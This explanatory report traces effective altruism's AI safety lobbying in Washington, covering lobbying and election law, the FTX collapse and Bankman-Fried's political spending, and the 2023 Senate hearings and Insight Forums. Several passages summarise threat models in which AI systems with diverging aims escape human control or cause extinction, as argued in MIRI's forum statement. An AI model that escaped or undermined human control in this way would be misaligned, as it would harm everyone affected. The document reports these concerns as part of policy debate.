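# Effective altruism and AI safety lobbying in Washington since the collapse of FTX

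## Who are the people and groups involved, and what may they legally do?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with money and time. One of its main causes is reducing the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence, and since the late 2010s EA donors and the AI safety groups they fund have tried to shape US federal AI policy. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in November 2022, they lost a major donor and much of their reputation. By the 2026 midterm elections they still had lobbyists in Washington, policy staff paid by outside groups, election committees and bills before Congress.

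### Effective altruism, longtermism and AI safety

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer set out effective altruism's central idea in 1972. He argued that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. An explainer by the news agency AFP, which The Standard of Hong Kong carried in October 2026, dates the organised movement to 2007, when Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to found GiveWell. GiveWell measures how much good charities do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate at least a tenth of their income. The movement's appeal comes from cost comparisons like the one in *Effective altruism in depth*, the introduction on its website. It says that insecticide-treated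 bednets can save a child's life for about $5,500, while governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save one.

AI became an EA cause by similar reasoning. People in EA look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected, and *Effective altruism in depth* puts the number of researchers on AI alignment (keeping AI systems' aims in line with human values) at a few thousand, against hundreds of thousands or more who work to make the systems stronger. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of the present, strengthened the case, because on this view a disaster that ended humanity would also be a loss to every later generation. According to the explainer in The Standard, a neighbouring movement, the rationalists, also drew EA towards AI. This online community formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned since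 the 2000s that a superintelligent AI might exterminate the human race.

The leading AI companies want to build systems that match or exceed people at every task. Such systems could dramatically speed up technical progress. One worry is that if their aims then diverged from human ones, people might permanently lose control of them and have as little say over their own future as chimpanzees have over theirs. Another is that a tiny elite in command of such systems could gather extreme power, even if the systems obeyed. A sceptic can doubt that the companies will succeed, that the systems' aims will diverge, or that people would fail to notice and correct the fault in time.

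AI safety is the research and policy work that tries to prevent severe harm of this sort. Many of its researchers and advocates have no ties to EA, which has tens of thousands of adherents worldwide. Public concern extends beyond the field. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. EA also supports causes other than AI safety. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health and development has for many years received much more money than AI (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026).

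### Who counts as EA-linked?

Four kinds of actor appear in the Washington story.

- Funders make grants to the rest. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.
- Research and policy institutes produce studies, proposals and trained people. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded with others inspired by EA, is one.
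- Advocacy groups press for particular laws or candidates, as the Public First network does in elections.
- AI company employees bring inside knowledge, and sometimes public alarm. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, quit Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", in a post that drew more than 100 million views.

People cross these lines. Karnofsky went from GiveWell to Open Philanthropy and then to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

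Effective altruism (EA) has no membership list, leader or spokesperson, and the Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement without directing it. *Effective altruism in depth* counts as a participant anyone who applies EA principles to find better ways of helping others, whatever the cause and however small the gift, so a person can belong without knowing it. The 2024 survey that Nolan and Forlini cite found a group that was 70% left-leaning and 68.8% male, with an average age of 32, but because the movement has no formal members, these figures describe only the people who chose to answer. In Washington politics, "the movement" is therefore shorthand for EA-linked funders and the AI safety groups that they support or work with.

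A workable test of whether a group is EA-linked considers whether much of its money comes from EA donors, whether its founders or leaders came from EA organisations, and whether it describes itself as part of EA or inspired by it. Self-description can be enough on its own, since the label has become a liability in Washington and few groups would claim it falsely. If a group does not claim the label, both its funding and its staff history should connect it to EA. Funding alone is not enough. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave $30 million to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2017 (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*), but hardly anyone would call OpenAI an EA organisation for that reason.

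Coefficient Giving clearly qualifies as an effective altruism (EA) group. Moskovitz and Tuna are among the biggest donors to EA causes, and Karnofsky, a founder of one of EA's first organisations, helped build and run the grantmaker. *Effective altruism in depth* calls it "a foundation inspired by effective altruism". That description comes from the movement, not the grantmaker, but the personal ties are enough evidence without it.

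Whether Anthropic counts as an EA group is disputed. Scribner reports that Time magazine found deep EA ties among the company's early staff and funders. One early investor was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX and EA's most famous donor until his conviction for fraud. Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, the chief executive. Yet neither Amodei has identified as an effective altruist, and Dario, whom AFP describes as a key figure in EA's early days, now distances himself from it. On the test above, Anthropic is EA-linked by origin because of its early funding and its people's ties to the movement. It does not follow that EA donors direct the company or that its lobbying serves their ends. Anthropic sells AI, which gives it commercial reasons to support some rules and oppose others, so attributing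 its political spending to EA requires separate evidence of motive.

### The legal routes to influence

American law regulates political influence according to its form, regardless of the cause. One set of rules applies when a charity publishes an argument for testing AI models before release, another when a paid lobbyist makes that argument to a senator's staff, and a third when it appears in a campaign advertisement.

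| Route | What the law allows | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) public charity | Research and education, limited lobbying, no campaigning | Its annual return, but not its donors' names |
| 501(c)(3) private foundation | Research and grants, no campaigning, a tax on any lobbying | Its annual return, with the names of large donors |
| 501(c)(4) social welfare group | Unlimited lobbying for its purpose, and campaigning that is not its main activity | Its annual return, with the size of large gifts but no names |
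| Registered lobbying | Paid contact with officials about policy | The client, the lobbyists, the issues and the quarterly spending |
| Fellow on outside pay | Temporary work in a government office, mainly for the fellow's education | In the Senate, the source and amount of pay; in the House, neither, as of 2018 |
| Super PAC | Unlimited election spending without coordination with candidates | Its donors, some of which may be nonprofits with unnamed donors |
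| Hard money | Up to $3,500 from one person to one candidate per election | Donors who give a campaign more than $200 |

A research institute is usually a 501(c)(3), so donations to it are tax-deductible. In exchange, it may not campaign at all, and lobbying may make up "no substantial part" of its work. The tax code does not define "substantial", so in 1976 Congress added an optional test with numerical limits. A charity that chooses this test may spend on lobbying 20% of its first $500,000 of expenditure, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the remainder, up to $1 million a year (Chung 2025, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*). An institute with a $5 million budget could thus spend $400,000, and one with a budget of $17 million or more could spend the full $1 million. A charity owes a 25% tax on any excess, and it loses its exemption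 if it normally spends more than one and a half times its allowance. Private foundations may not use the test and owe a 20% tax on whatever they spend on lobbying.

For AI policy, the exclusions from the tax code's definition of lobbying matter more than the caps on lobbying. Nonpartisan research generally does not count as lobbying, nor does testimony that a committee has officially requested, or contact with executive agencies about anything other than legislation. Without using any of its lobbying allowance, an institute can publish a study of how governments might license AI models, present it to a Senate committee at the committee's request, and advise an agency on how to test the models.

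Donations to a 501(c)(4) are not tax-deductible, but the group has more political freedom than a charity. It may lobby without limit in support of its purpose, and lobbying can be its only activity. It may also back candidates, as long as this is not its primary activity. The law is vague about what counts as primary, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) considers staff time, volunteers and resources as well as money. The agency proposed clearer rules in 2013 and received a record number of public comments, but it never finished the rules, and Congress has since barred it from spending money on new ones. A 501(c)(4) can also keep its donors more private than a charity can. A public charity must give the IRS the names of people who contribute $5,000 or more, though the public does not see them. Since 2020, a 501(c)(4) has had to report only the amounts, and it keeps the names in its own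 files in case the IRS asks for them.

A separate statute, the Lobbying Disclosure Act, governs registration as a lobbyist. *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), from the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, defines a lobbyist as someone who works for pay, makes more than one lobbying contact with a covered official, and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over any three months. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president, White House employees and political appointees. An organisation with its own lobbyists must register within 45 days if it spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. For an outside firm, the threshold is $3,500 in quarterly income from the client. Registrants must then file quarterly reports of activity and spending, with larger sums rounded to the nearest $10,000, and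 half-yearly reports of political contributions.

These thresholds leave a good deal of activity undisclosed. A policy analyst who spends one day in ten preparing for and attending meetings with congressional staff is not legally a lobbyist. Funders can also go unlisted, because an outside organisation appears as an affiliate only if it contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter towards the lobbying and takes an active part in planning or supervising it. The guidance treats "merely donating" as passive. The two statutes also define lobbying differently, so a group can truthfully report two quite different totals for the same year. A call to the White House about an executive order on AI can be a lobbying contact under the disclosure act, but it is not lobbying under the tax code because no legislation is at stake. An advertisement that asks voters to telephone Congress about a bill is lobbying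 under the tax code, but it is not a lobbying contact under the disclosure act because it is not addressed to an official.

Fellows work in government but are paid by outside sponsors, as are the technology specialists whom the Horizon fellowship places in federal offices. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) permits this arrangement as an exception to the ban on private support for official work, if the programme mainly educates the fellow and gives no undue advantage to special interests. The fellow's duties may not benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly, beyond broadening the fellow's own knowledge. In the manual's example, a drug company's scientist may join the Science Committee's staff if she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit her employer. The rule is harder to apply to a nonprofit that wants stricter AI law, because it has no product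 to protect and the manual's examples do not settle whether passage of a bill it favours would count as a benefit.

Disclosure rules are weaker for fellowships than for lobbying. The Senate requires a report of who pays a fellow and how much. The House had no such rule when the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, published *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*. Of 442 Senate reports filed between April 2016 and July 2018, about 14% omitted the source of the money, though compliance may have changed since. Even a complete report may not show where the money originated, because a fellowship programme need not say who funds it. Federal agencies can also take in outside staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and the Office of Personnel Management lists certified nonprofits among the eligible partners. The agency may pay all, part or none of the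 salary, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement*.

A separate regulator, the Federal Election Commission (FEC), oversees elections. For 2025–2026, the FEC's *Limits on contributions made by nonconnected PACs* lists a limit of $3,500 per person per election on hard money, which goes directly to a candidate's campaign. Primary and general elections count separately, so one donor can give a candidate $7,000 across the two.

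A super PAC may take any sum from a person, company or union and spend it for or against a candidate, but it may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling allowed corporations and unions to spend independently on elections and a lower court, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, allowed unlimited contributions for that purpose. The Federal Election Commission's *Nonconnected PAC Operations, Part 1* (2026) requires a super PAC to register once it has raised or spent more than $1,000 in a year and to record the name, address, occupation and employer of anyone who gives over $200. In 2026 super PACs had to report quarterly or monthly.

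A super PAC's donor list can still leave out the original donors, because a 501(c)(4) may give to one, which then reports only the nonprofit's name. Groups aligned with both parties raise money this way. Issue One, a group that campaigns for tighter rules on political money, calculated that the Republican-aligned Senate Leadership Fund received about a third of its 2025 income, $35 million, from its affiliated nonprofit, One Nation. The Democratic-aligned House Majority PAC received about a sixth of its 2025 income, $11 million, from an affiliated nonprofit.

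## What did the movement have in Washington before FTX collapsed, and what did it lose?

By 2022 EA money reached Washington through two channels. Open Philanthropy had spent more than three years building up a think tank that advised officials on AI and national security. Sam Bankman-Fried and his brother Gabe were paying for lobbyists, advertisements and congressional campaigns, most of them in the name of preventing pandemics. When FTX failed, the brothers' operation collapsed within days, but the think tank kept its funding.

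### Open Philanthropy's think tank

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. Georgetown announced the grant in *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence and Policy Comes to Georgetown*. The founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency, and sat on a commission on AI that Congress had created in 2018. CSET was to give government and the media nonpartisan technical advice, beginning with AI and security, and to prepare people for policy jobs.

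Open Philanthropy explained its reasons for funding the center in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected that people would demand government action more often if AI kept improving quickly, and that nobody could yet foresee which actions would help. Officials would therefore need good advisers before they needed any particular policy. Open Philanthropy also thought that national security officials often mistook technological superiority for safety, a point it took from a report by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy. A country can lead in AI and still suffer accidents or enter an arms race that makes everyone less secure.

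In 2019 Open Philanthropy, the largest EA donor, made its case for the CSET grant without arguing for AI regulation. It listed among the risks that CSET might draw attention to AI and so hasten regulation, which could do harm if it came too early. Critics have since accused EA donors of paying for tougher AI rules.

CSET had some links to EA. Its director of strategy, Helen Toner, had come from Open Philanthropy, which believed Matheny broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible at the lowest cost. But other members of the founding team came from the CIA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon.

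Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021 and, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*, another $38.9 million that August, which brought its commitment to almost $102 million. By then Dewey Murdick was the director. Open Philanthropy had written in 2019 that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left, so the larger grant suggests that it had come to trust the center as well as Matheny.

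When it announced the new money, CSET reported more than 50 full-time staff and more than 120 publications. Former employees were working at the National Security Council, in the White House science office and in Congress, and some current staff held fellowships in the legislative and executive branches. This is the centre's own account and does not show what these people did in their jobs, but it does show that the plan to train people for government was leading to jobs there.

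### The Bankman-Frieds' political network

Gabe Bankman-Fried, who had answered constituents' letters for Representative Sean Casten of Illinois, founded Guarding Against Pandemics, a 501(c)(4), in July 2020. His brother Sam was its main backer. The group's first major goal was to get $30 billion for pandemic prevention into the Democrats' 2021 budget bill, as a down payment on a $65 billion Biden administration plan.

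The group's appeal to EA donors that year, *Guarding Against Pandemics*, made its case using the movement's usual criteria. It argued that governments could spend far more on the problem than private donors could, that nobody had lobbied on it systematically, and that Covid-19 had made the public temporarily receptive. It also acknowledged that there might be no useful way to measure what lobbying and campaign donations achieve.

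Most of what outsiders know about the operation's size comes from Diamond's *Before FTX collapse, founder poured millions into pandemic prevention*, a November 2022 Washington Post investigation based on lobbying disclosures, federal records and more than twenty interviews. It found that the group had spent over $1 million on lobbying in the previous year and employed at least 26 lobbyists. One had been a senior aide to Joe Manchin, the West Virginia senator whose vote the budget bill needed. The firm of Tom Ridge, a former homeland security secretary, also worked for the group.

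The bill never contained close to $30 billion for pandemics, and Manchin then blocked it, according to an extract from the news site Puck on Election Law Blog. The brothers turned to California, where Guarding Against Pandemics put $12 million into a ballot measure that would have taxed the wealthy to pay for pandemic prevention. The measure's backers lacked support and postponed the vote until 2024. Some officials and experts who dealt with the brothers told Diamond that they were grateful for the attention but found the pair politically inexperienced. One pandemic expert thought they were earnest but had no clear goals.

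They also turned to elections. NBC News' *Brothers behind Democrats' 'crypto PAC' say they're actually pandemic-focused* reports that Guarding Against Pandemics vetted candidates of both parties and endorsed those it considered champions of pandemic prevention, and that Protect Our Future, a super PAC run by Democratic operatives, then chose some of the endorsed Democrats and ran advertising for them. Sam Bankman-Fried gave $27 million of the super PAC's $28.5 million, according to The Star News Network's *FTX Founder Funded Phoenix-Based PAC That Helped Democrats in 2022* (2022). He became the second-biggest Democratic donor of the midterms, according to Stars and Stripes (2022). Ryan Salame, another FTX executive, gave $12 million to a separate PAC for Republicans.

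FTX also lobbied in Washington for its own business interests. The company and its US arm spent up to $330,000 a quarter on lobbying, according to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried's favorite lobby group is on life support* (2023). Bankman-Fried favoured a bill that would have put cryptocurrency under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission rather than the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Intercept's *FTX-Backed PACs Expand the Crypto Lobby in Congress* (2022) treated that bill as the likelier reason for his interest in Congress.

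The FTX Future Fund, which Bankman-Fried started in 2022, gave grants and left campaigning to the others. By June it had made 262 grants and investments, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism*. Recipients included a Cornell academic who studied AI alignment and an organisation that did legal research on AI and biosecurity. The fund also promised more than $25 million for work on biological threats. Diamond found that he, his brother and their network had spent at least $70 million on pandemic prevention since October 2021, including research, lobbying and campaign money.

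AI hardly figured in the lobbying or the elections. Sam Bankman-Fried said that he also worried about AI and nuclear war, but that his greatest worry was a virus deadlier than Covid-19. Gabe told NBC News that they had picked pandemics partly because of the political opening. In November 2022, EA thus lost a political operation that had not yet turned to AI, though its main donor might well have directed it there later.

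### The race in Oregon's 6th district

Protect Our Future spent more on Carrick Flynn than on any other candidate. Flynn was one of nine Democrats who competed in May 2022 for the nomination to a House seat Oregon had gained after the 2020 census. He had grown up in the state and had recently moved back after working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. MIT Technology Review describes him as effective altruism's first political candidate.

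His supporters argued that no member of Congress treated pandemic prevention as their top priority. Few members opposed the Biden plan, they said, but none was fighting hard enough to get it funded, and one determined member might change that. *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power*, an essay from within the movement, quotes this reasoning and argues against it.

By 12 May the super PAC had spent $10.3 million on the race, according to federal records reviewed by the Portland newspaper Willamette Week in *Where Else Sam Bankman-Fried Has Scattered His Cryptocurrency Fortune* (2022). In the last days it also spent $813,000 on an advertisement against the front-runner, the state legislator Andrea Salinas. Willamette Week's *Crypto Billionaire’s Super PAC Goes Negative in Final Days* (2022) noted that this was the group's first attack on anyone in the six races it had entered.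 It spent more than $11 million in total. Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried learns crypto donations don’t always win elections* quotes Andrew Mayersohn of OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, calling this "several times the previous record" for one group in one House primary.

More of Bankman-Fried's money came through other groups. Justice Unites Us, a new super PAC whose mission was to support Asian Americans in politics, spent $846,000 on Flynn, who is white. It reported the spending in April but did not have to name its donor, Protect Our Future, until after the primary (*Willamette Week's Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn (2022)*).

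House Majority PAC, the main super PAC of the House Democrats, also spent about $1 million supporting Flynn. *A major Democratic group sold out to a crypto billionaire*, an openly angry article on the liberal site Daily Kos, says that the PAC had never intervened in a primary of this kind and that its intervention began days after Bankman-Fried gave it $6 million on 4 April. The timing suggests that the gift bought the PAC's support, but does not prove it. Oregon's public broadcaster, OPB (2022), reported that six of Flynn's rivals condemned the intervention in a joint statement. They could only guess at the gift, because it too became public after the vote. One of the six, the engineer Matt West, complained to the Federal Election Commission that Flynn and Bankman-Fried were illegally coordinating. Flynn's spokesman told Michigan Public (2022) that the two men had never met.

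Flynn lost to Salinas, who had 24,657 votes (36.6%) to his 12,499 (18.6%) with about 92% of the vote counted, according to GameTimePA's *2022 Oregon U.S. House* (2022). Spending on his behalf from all sources was about $14 million, or about $1,100 for each of those votes.

That total comes from Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022), which attributed Flynn's defeat to his own campaign. He never tried to meet the mayor of Salem, the district's largest city, and he alienated environmentalists, who matter in an Oregon Democratic primary. MIT Technology Review gave more weight to suspicion of the money. Few locals had heard of Flynn before they saw his many television advertisements, he had voted in only two of the past 30 elections, and one constituent called him "Mr. Creepy Funds". Slow Boring's *Understanding Effective Altruism's move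 into politics* pointed out that Salinas also had outside help, mostly from the Hispanic House Democrats' super PAC.

Effective altruists who reviewed the result blamed his lack of local allies and the association with cryptocurrency. They noticed that his opponents had hardly attacked EA itself, and some took this as a sign that a better-prepared candidate from the movement could win.

Bankman-Fried's money did not by itself make candidates lose. Valerie Foushee in North Carolina and Morgan McGarvey in Kentucky won their primaries on the day Flynn lost, both with Protect Our Future's support. But both already had political careers, and the super PAC spent more in Oregon than in its eight other races up to then combined. Spending so much on an unknown candidate seems to have made people ask who was paying, and Flynn had no local record to point to in response. That September, Bankman-Fried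 himself said that further spending brought diminishing returns.

### Safe seats and likely winners

Flynn was an exception among the 27 candidates whom Protect Our Future supported in 2022. After the midterms, a critique on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, objected that the super PAC had mostly backed likely winners in safe Democratic seats, who did not necessarily have the strongest plans on pandemics. It also argued that the super PAC, which had spent only in primaries, should have helped Democrats beat Republicans in November if the goal was to pass the Biden plan.

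The early spending partly fits the complaint. Two of the largest beneficiaries after Flynn on Willamette Week's list, Lucy McBath of Georgia ($1.9 million) and Shontel Brown of Ohio ($1 million), were sitting members of Congress. But McBath was far from certain to win, because redistricting had forced her to run against another incumbent.

There is a respectable case for the strategy, because the primary in a safe seat in effect decides who goes to Congress, and primaries are cheap. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Bankman-Fried, told The Intercept that the PACs wanted to support champions of pandemic prevention and show other politicians that taking up the cause would win them allies. But if a candidate would have won anyway, the donor has not changed who sits in Congress and can hope only for goodwill, which is as useful to the owner of a cryptocurrency exchange as it is for securing pandemic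 funding.

This is why people kept suspecting that the brothers' work on pandemics was a cover for cryptocurrency interests. The Forum critique counted 16 of the 27 candidates as friendly to cryptocurrency or well placed on relevant committees. The count is weak evidence, because the critique gave no comparable figure for Congress as a whole and at least one of the committee posts was out of date. Bankman-Fried's other giving is stronger evidence. He gave $2 million to a cryptocurrency industry PAC, according to NBC News, and donated to several members of the Senate Agriculture Committee, which oversees the regulator he preferred. A pandemic adviser to the family told Diamond that Gabe's concern was certainly genuine but that he did not know what to make of Sam. Both motives may have been real, and the same donations could serve either.

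### November 2022: money, people and reputation

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after the discovery that it had used customers' deposits to prop up a sister company. Bankman-Fried resigned as chief executive the same day. His fortune of about $16 billion was gone within a week.

The financial loss is the best documented, because recipients announced it themselves. The Future Fund's leaders resigned on the eve of the bankruptcy and warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (quoted in Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt*, 2022). Stanford University withdrew its announcement of a $1.5 million grant for pandemic research. The Intercept had received $500,000 of a promised $4 million for reporting on pandemics and biosafety when the grant stopped.

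Groups also risked losing money they had already received. Diamond found that staff at several groups feared people who had lost their savings in FTX would try to reclaim the brothers' donations, and that many refused to speak publicly for that reason. That December, the investigative newsroom ProPublica (2022) said it would return the $1.6 million it had received from a $5 million grant, without waiting for a demand. A group in this position lost both its future income and money it had already budgeted and perhaps spent.

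Bankman-Fried had planned to give away up to $1 billion by the end of 2022. Much of the wealth behind that plan turned out to belong to other people, so the figure is a poor measure of what the movement lost.

Politicians could distance themselves from Bankman-Fried more easily, by giving away his donations. Becca Balint, who had just won Vermont's House seat, said she would give a $2,900 donation from him to charity. But the large sums were in advertising by outside groups, which candidates could not give back because the money never passed through their hands. In Balint's own primary, a super PAC with no visible funds had suddenly spent more than $1 million on her behalf. Puck's *Inside S.B.F.'s Woke Shit Influence Scheme* traced the money to a plan by Bankman-Fried's political aides that also involved Nishad Singh, one of his deputies at FTX. They had first favoured Balint's rival, Molly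 Gray, but Gabe's group lost enthusiasm for Gray after a disappointing video call. Balint's team may not have known any of this.

Prosecutors alleged that Bankman-Fried had steered tens of millions of dollars in illegal contributions to both parties to gain influence over cryptocurrency regulation. They later dropped the campaign finance charge, as Public Citizen's *Cryptobros United* notes, and his conviction in November 2023 was for fraud and related crimes. Two other FTX executives, Singh and Salame, pleaded guilty to conspiring to make unlawful political contributions.

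The movement lost its people in Washington almost as fast as it lost its money. Gabe Bankman-Fried resigned from Guarding Against Pandemics, and his interim successor, Keenan Lantz, admitted that the group's future was uncertain. A communications firm that had been building up its name in Washington stopped work. According to The Block, every outside lobbying firm FTX had hired ended its contract around the time of the bankruptcy. CNBC's *Washington lobbyists sever ties with FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried* reported that lobbyists who had worked for the company and for Gabe's group said they had cut their ties with the exchange. Disclosure filings and public statements document these departures. Most of those who left were hired professionals with other clients, and the brothers lost the relationships these professionals had opened for them.

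Damage to reputation is harder to measure. Press criticism followed immediately. Within a week of the bankruptcy, Tiku (2022) wrote in the Washington Post article *The do-gooder movement that shielded Sam Bankman-Fried from scrutiny* that EA stood at a crossroads. EA could not easily disown Bankman-Fried, because he had met William MacAskill, one of its founders, while still a student and had become the best-known example of "earning to give", the EA idea of seeking a high income in order to donate it. Some of the hostility was older than the scandal. In October 2022, MIT Technology Review had criticised the movement for leaving decisions about the world's future to a small group of technocrats with a few billionaire donors.

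Four years after FTX collapsed, AFP described EA as having grown steadily until 2022 and then suffered badly from the collapse. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism said the movement had been through several difficult years before it was "on an up" again, and pointed to attendance at its New York conference in October 2026. His account of the bad years is more credible than his claim of a recovery, which he has a strong interest in making. None of the sources here surveyed congressional staff, so we can't tell how much the scandal reduced access to Congress for AI safety advocates who had never taken FTX's money.

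### What the collapse left standing

Open Philanthropy's money had no connection to FTX. By the autumn of 2022, the organization had directed $260 million to work on the risks of advanced AI, and its agreements with Georgetown ran to 2025. CSET's former staff kept their government jobs, which had never depended on Bankman-Fried.

The two sources of money had supported some of the same groups, including Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on long-term risks and received a combined total of more than $15 million from them in 2022. Such groups now had one large patron instead of the two they had expected, and the movement's work in Washington came to depend more on Moskovitz and Tuna. The movement had few lobbyists left and no sizable election committee, but it still had a funder with billions and a network of AI specialists in and around government. Congress began asking for those specialists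 a few months later.

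## How did AI safety regain a hearing in Washington in 2023?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. About a year later Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, asked a room of experts how likely AI was to end in doom. The effective altruism movement's earlier work in Washington had hardly touched on extinction by AI, so AI safety was closer to gaining Congress's attention for the first time than to regaining it.

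### The letter, the hearing and the statement

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark co-founded, acted first, with an open letter dated 22 March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signers included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks. By September more than 30,000 people had signed. The institute claimed in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) that the letter had set off the global conversation about AI risk, which understates ChatGPT's role. Few people at the leading AI companies signed, and the companies did not pause.

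On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Altman suggested that the government might license the most powerful models. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) records a brief and rather odd discussion of extinction. Blumenthal read out an old remark of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but said Altman might have meant its effect on jobs. Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out Altman had still not named his worst fear. Altman replied that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", without saying how.

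The Hill reported that Republicans and Democrats asked largely similar questions that day, on matters from intellectual property to employment. Senators of both parties were uneasy about AI by May, but most of the concerns they raised had little to do with losing control of it.

Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit funded by Open Philanthropy, put extinction in the headlines with a one-sentence statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, according to Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about AI's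 dangers. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and led AI research at Meta, did not sign. Meta's other leaders did not sign either, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, kept the statement to 22 words because, he told Roose, a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. He also said that many people in the field had until then admitted their fears only in private. The short text let people sign even if they disagreed about the remedy, but it meant they had not endorsed any policy that a senator could put in a bill.

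### The Insight Forums

In June Schumer said that ordinary committee hearings were too slow for AI and that he would bring experts to the Senate himself. He held nine closed AI Insight Forums between September and December with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The four senators called themselves the Senate AI Working Group and counted more than 150 participants at the forums.

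The forum on 13 September drew the most attention. More than 65 senators came to hear 22 guests but could not ask questions, according to Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023). About 60% of the guests were public figures from big technology companies, including Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. *Topics and Issues*, a list that the trade association CDIA compiled from news accounts, also includes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Tristan Harris, a critic of social media. Senator Elizabeth Warren called closed sessions for technology giants a terrible precedent. When Schumer asked whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, every guest raised a hand.

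Tegmark and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen both spoke at the second forum, on 24 October. A week earlier, Andreessen had published a manifesto that seemed to equate AI regulation with murder. In his *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), Tegmark argued that AI systems people could control would deliver nearly all the benefits anyone had yet conceived, so nobody needed to build the uncontrollable kind. He wanted developers to prove that a powerful system was safe before they released it. He offered senators who feared for American innovation the example of Three Mile Island, to show that regulation could also protect an industry from the consequences of an accident. Better oversight could probably have prevented that 1979 reactor accident, he wrote, and the United States authorised no new nuclear plants for over 30 years after it.

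Schumer devoted the eighth forum, on 6 December, to "doomsday scenarios". Miller lists 17 guests. They included Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky works. Anthropic and OpenAI each sent a senior scientist. Among the others were a union official, researchers on AI's social effects, a robotics executive and two investors, Andrew Ng and Andreessen's colleague Martin Casado. At least four of the 17 worked for organisations with ties to EA: MIRI, Russell's center at Berkeley, Anthropic and CSET. Congressional staff filled the room, but apart from the hosts only two senators attended any part of the session.

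Schumer began by giving each guest 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)", AI researchers' slang for the probability that advanced AI leads to catastrophe. Bourgon's answer was in the double digits. Russell rejected the question on the grounds that people will decide whether the catastrophe happens, rather than just forecast it like the weather.

The safety advocates' written statements show how much they disagreed. *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) contained the starkest warning. Bourgon wrote that if developers built AI smarter than humans before they learned to align it, the most likely outcome was human extinction. He argued that developers grow today's systems by training them and don't understand what goes on inside, so they can't count on controlling anything smarter than themselves. He asked for a national registry of advanced chips and a coalition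 of countries that would neither build nor allow such systems until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe.

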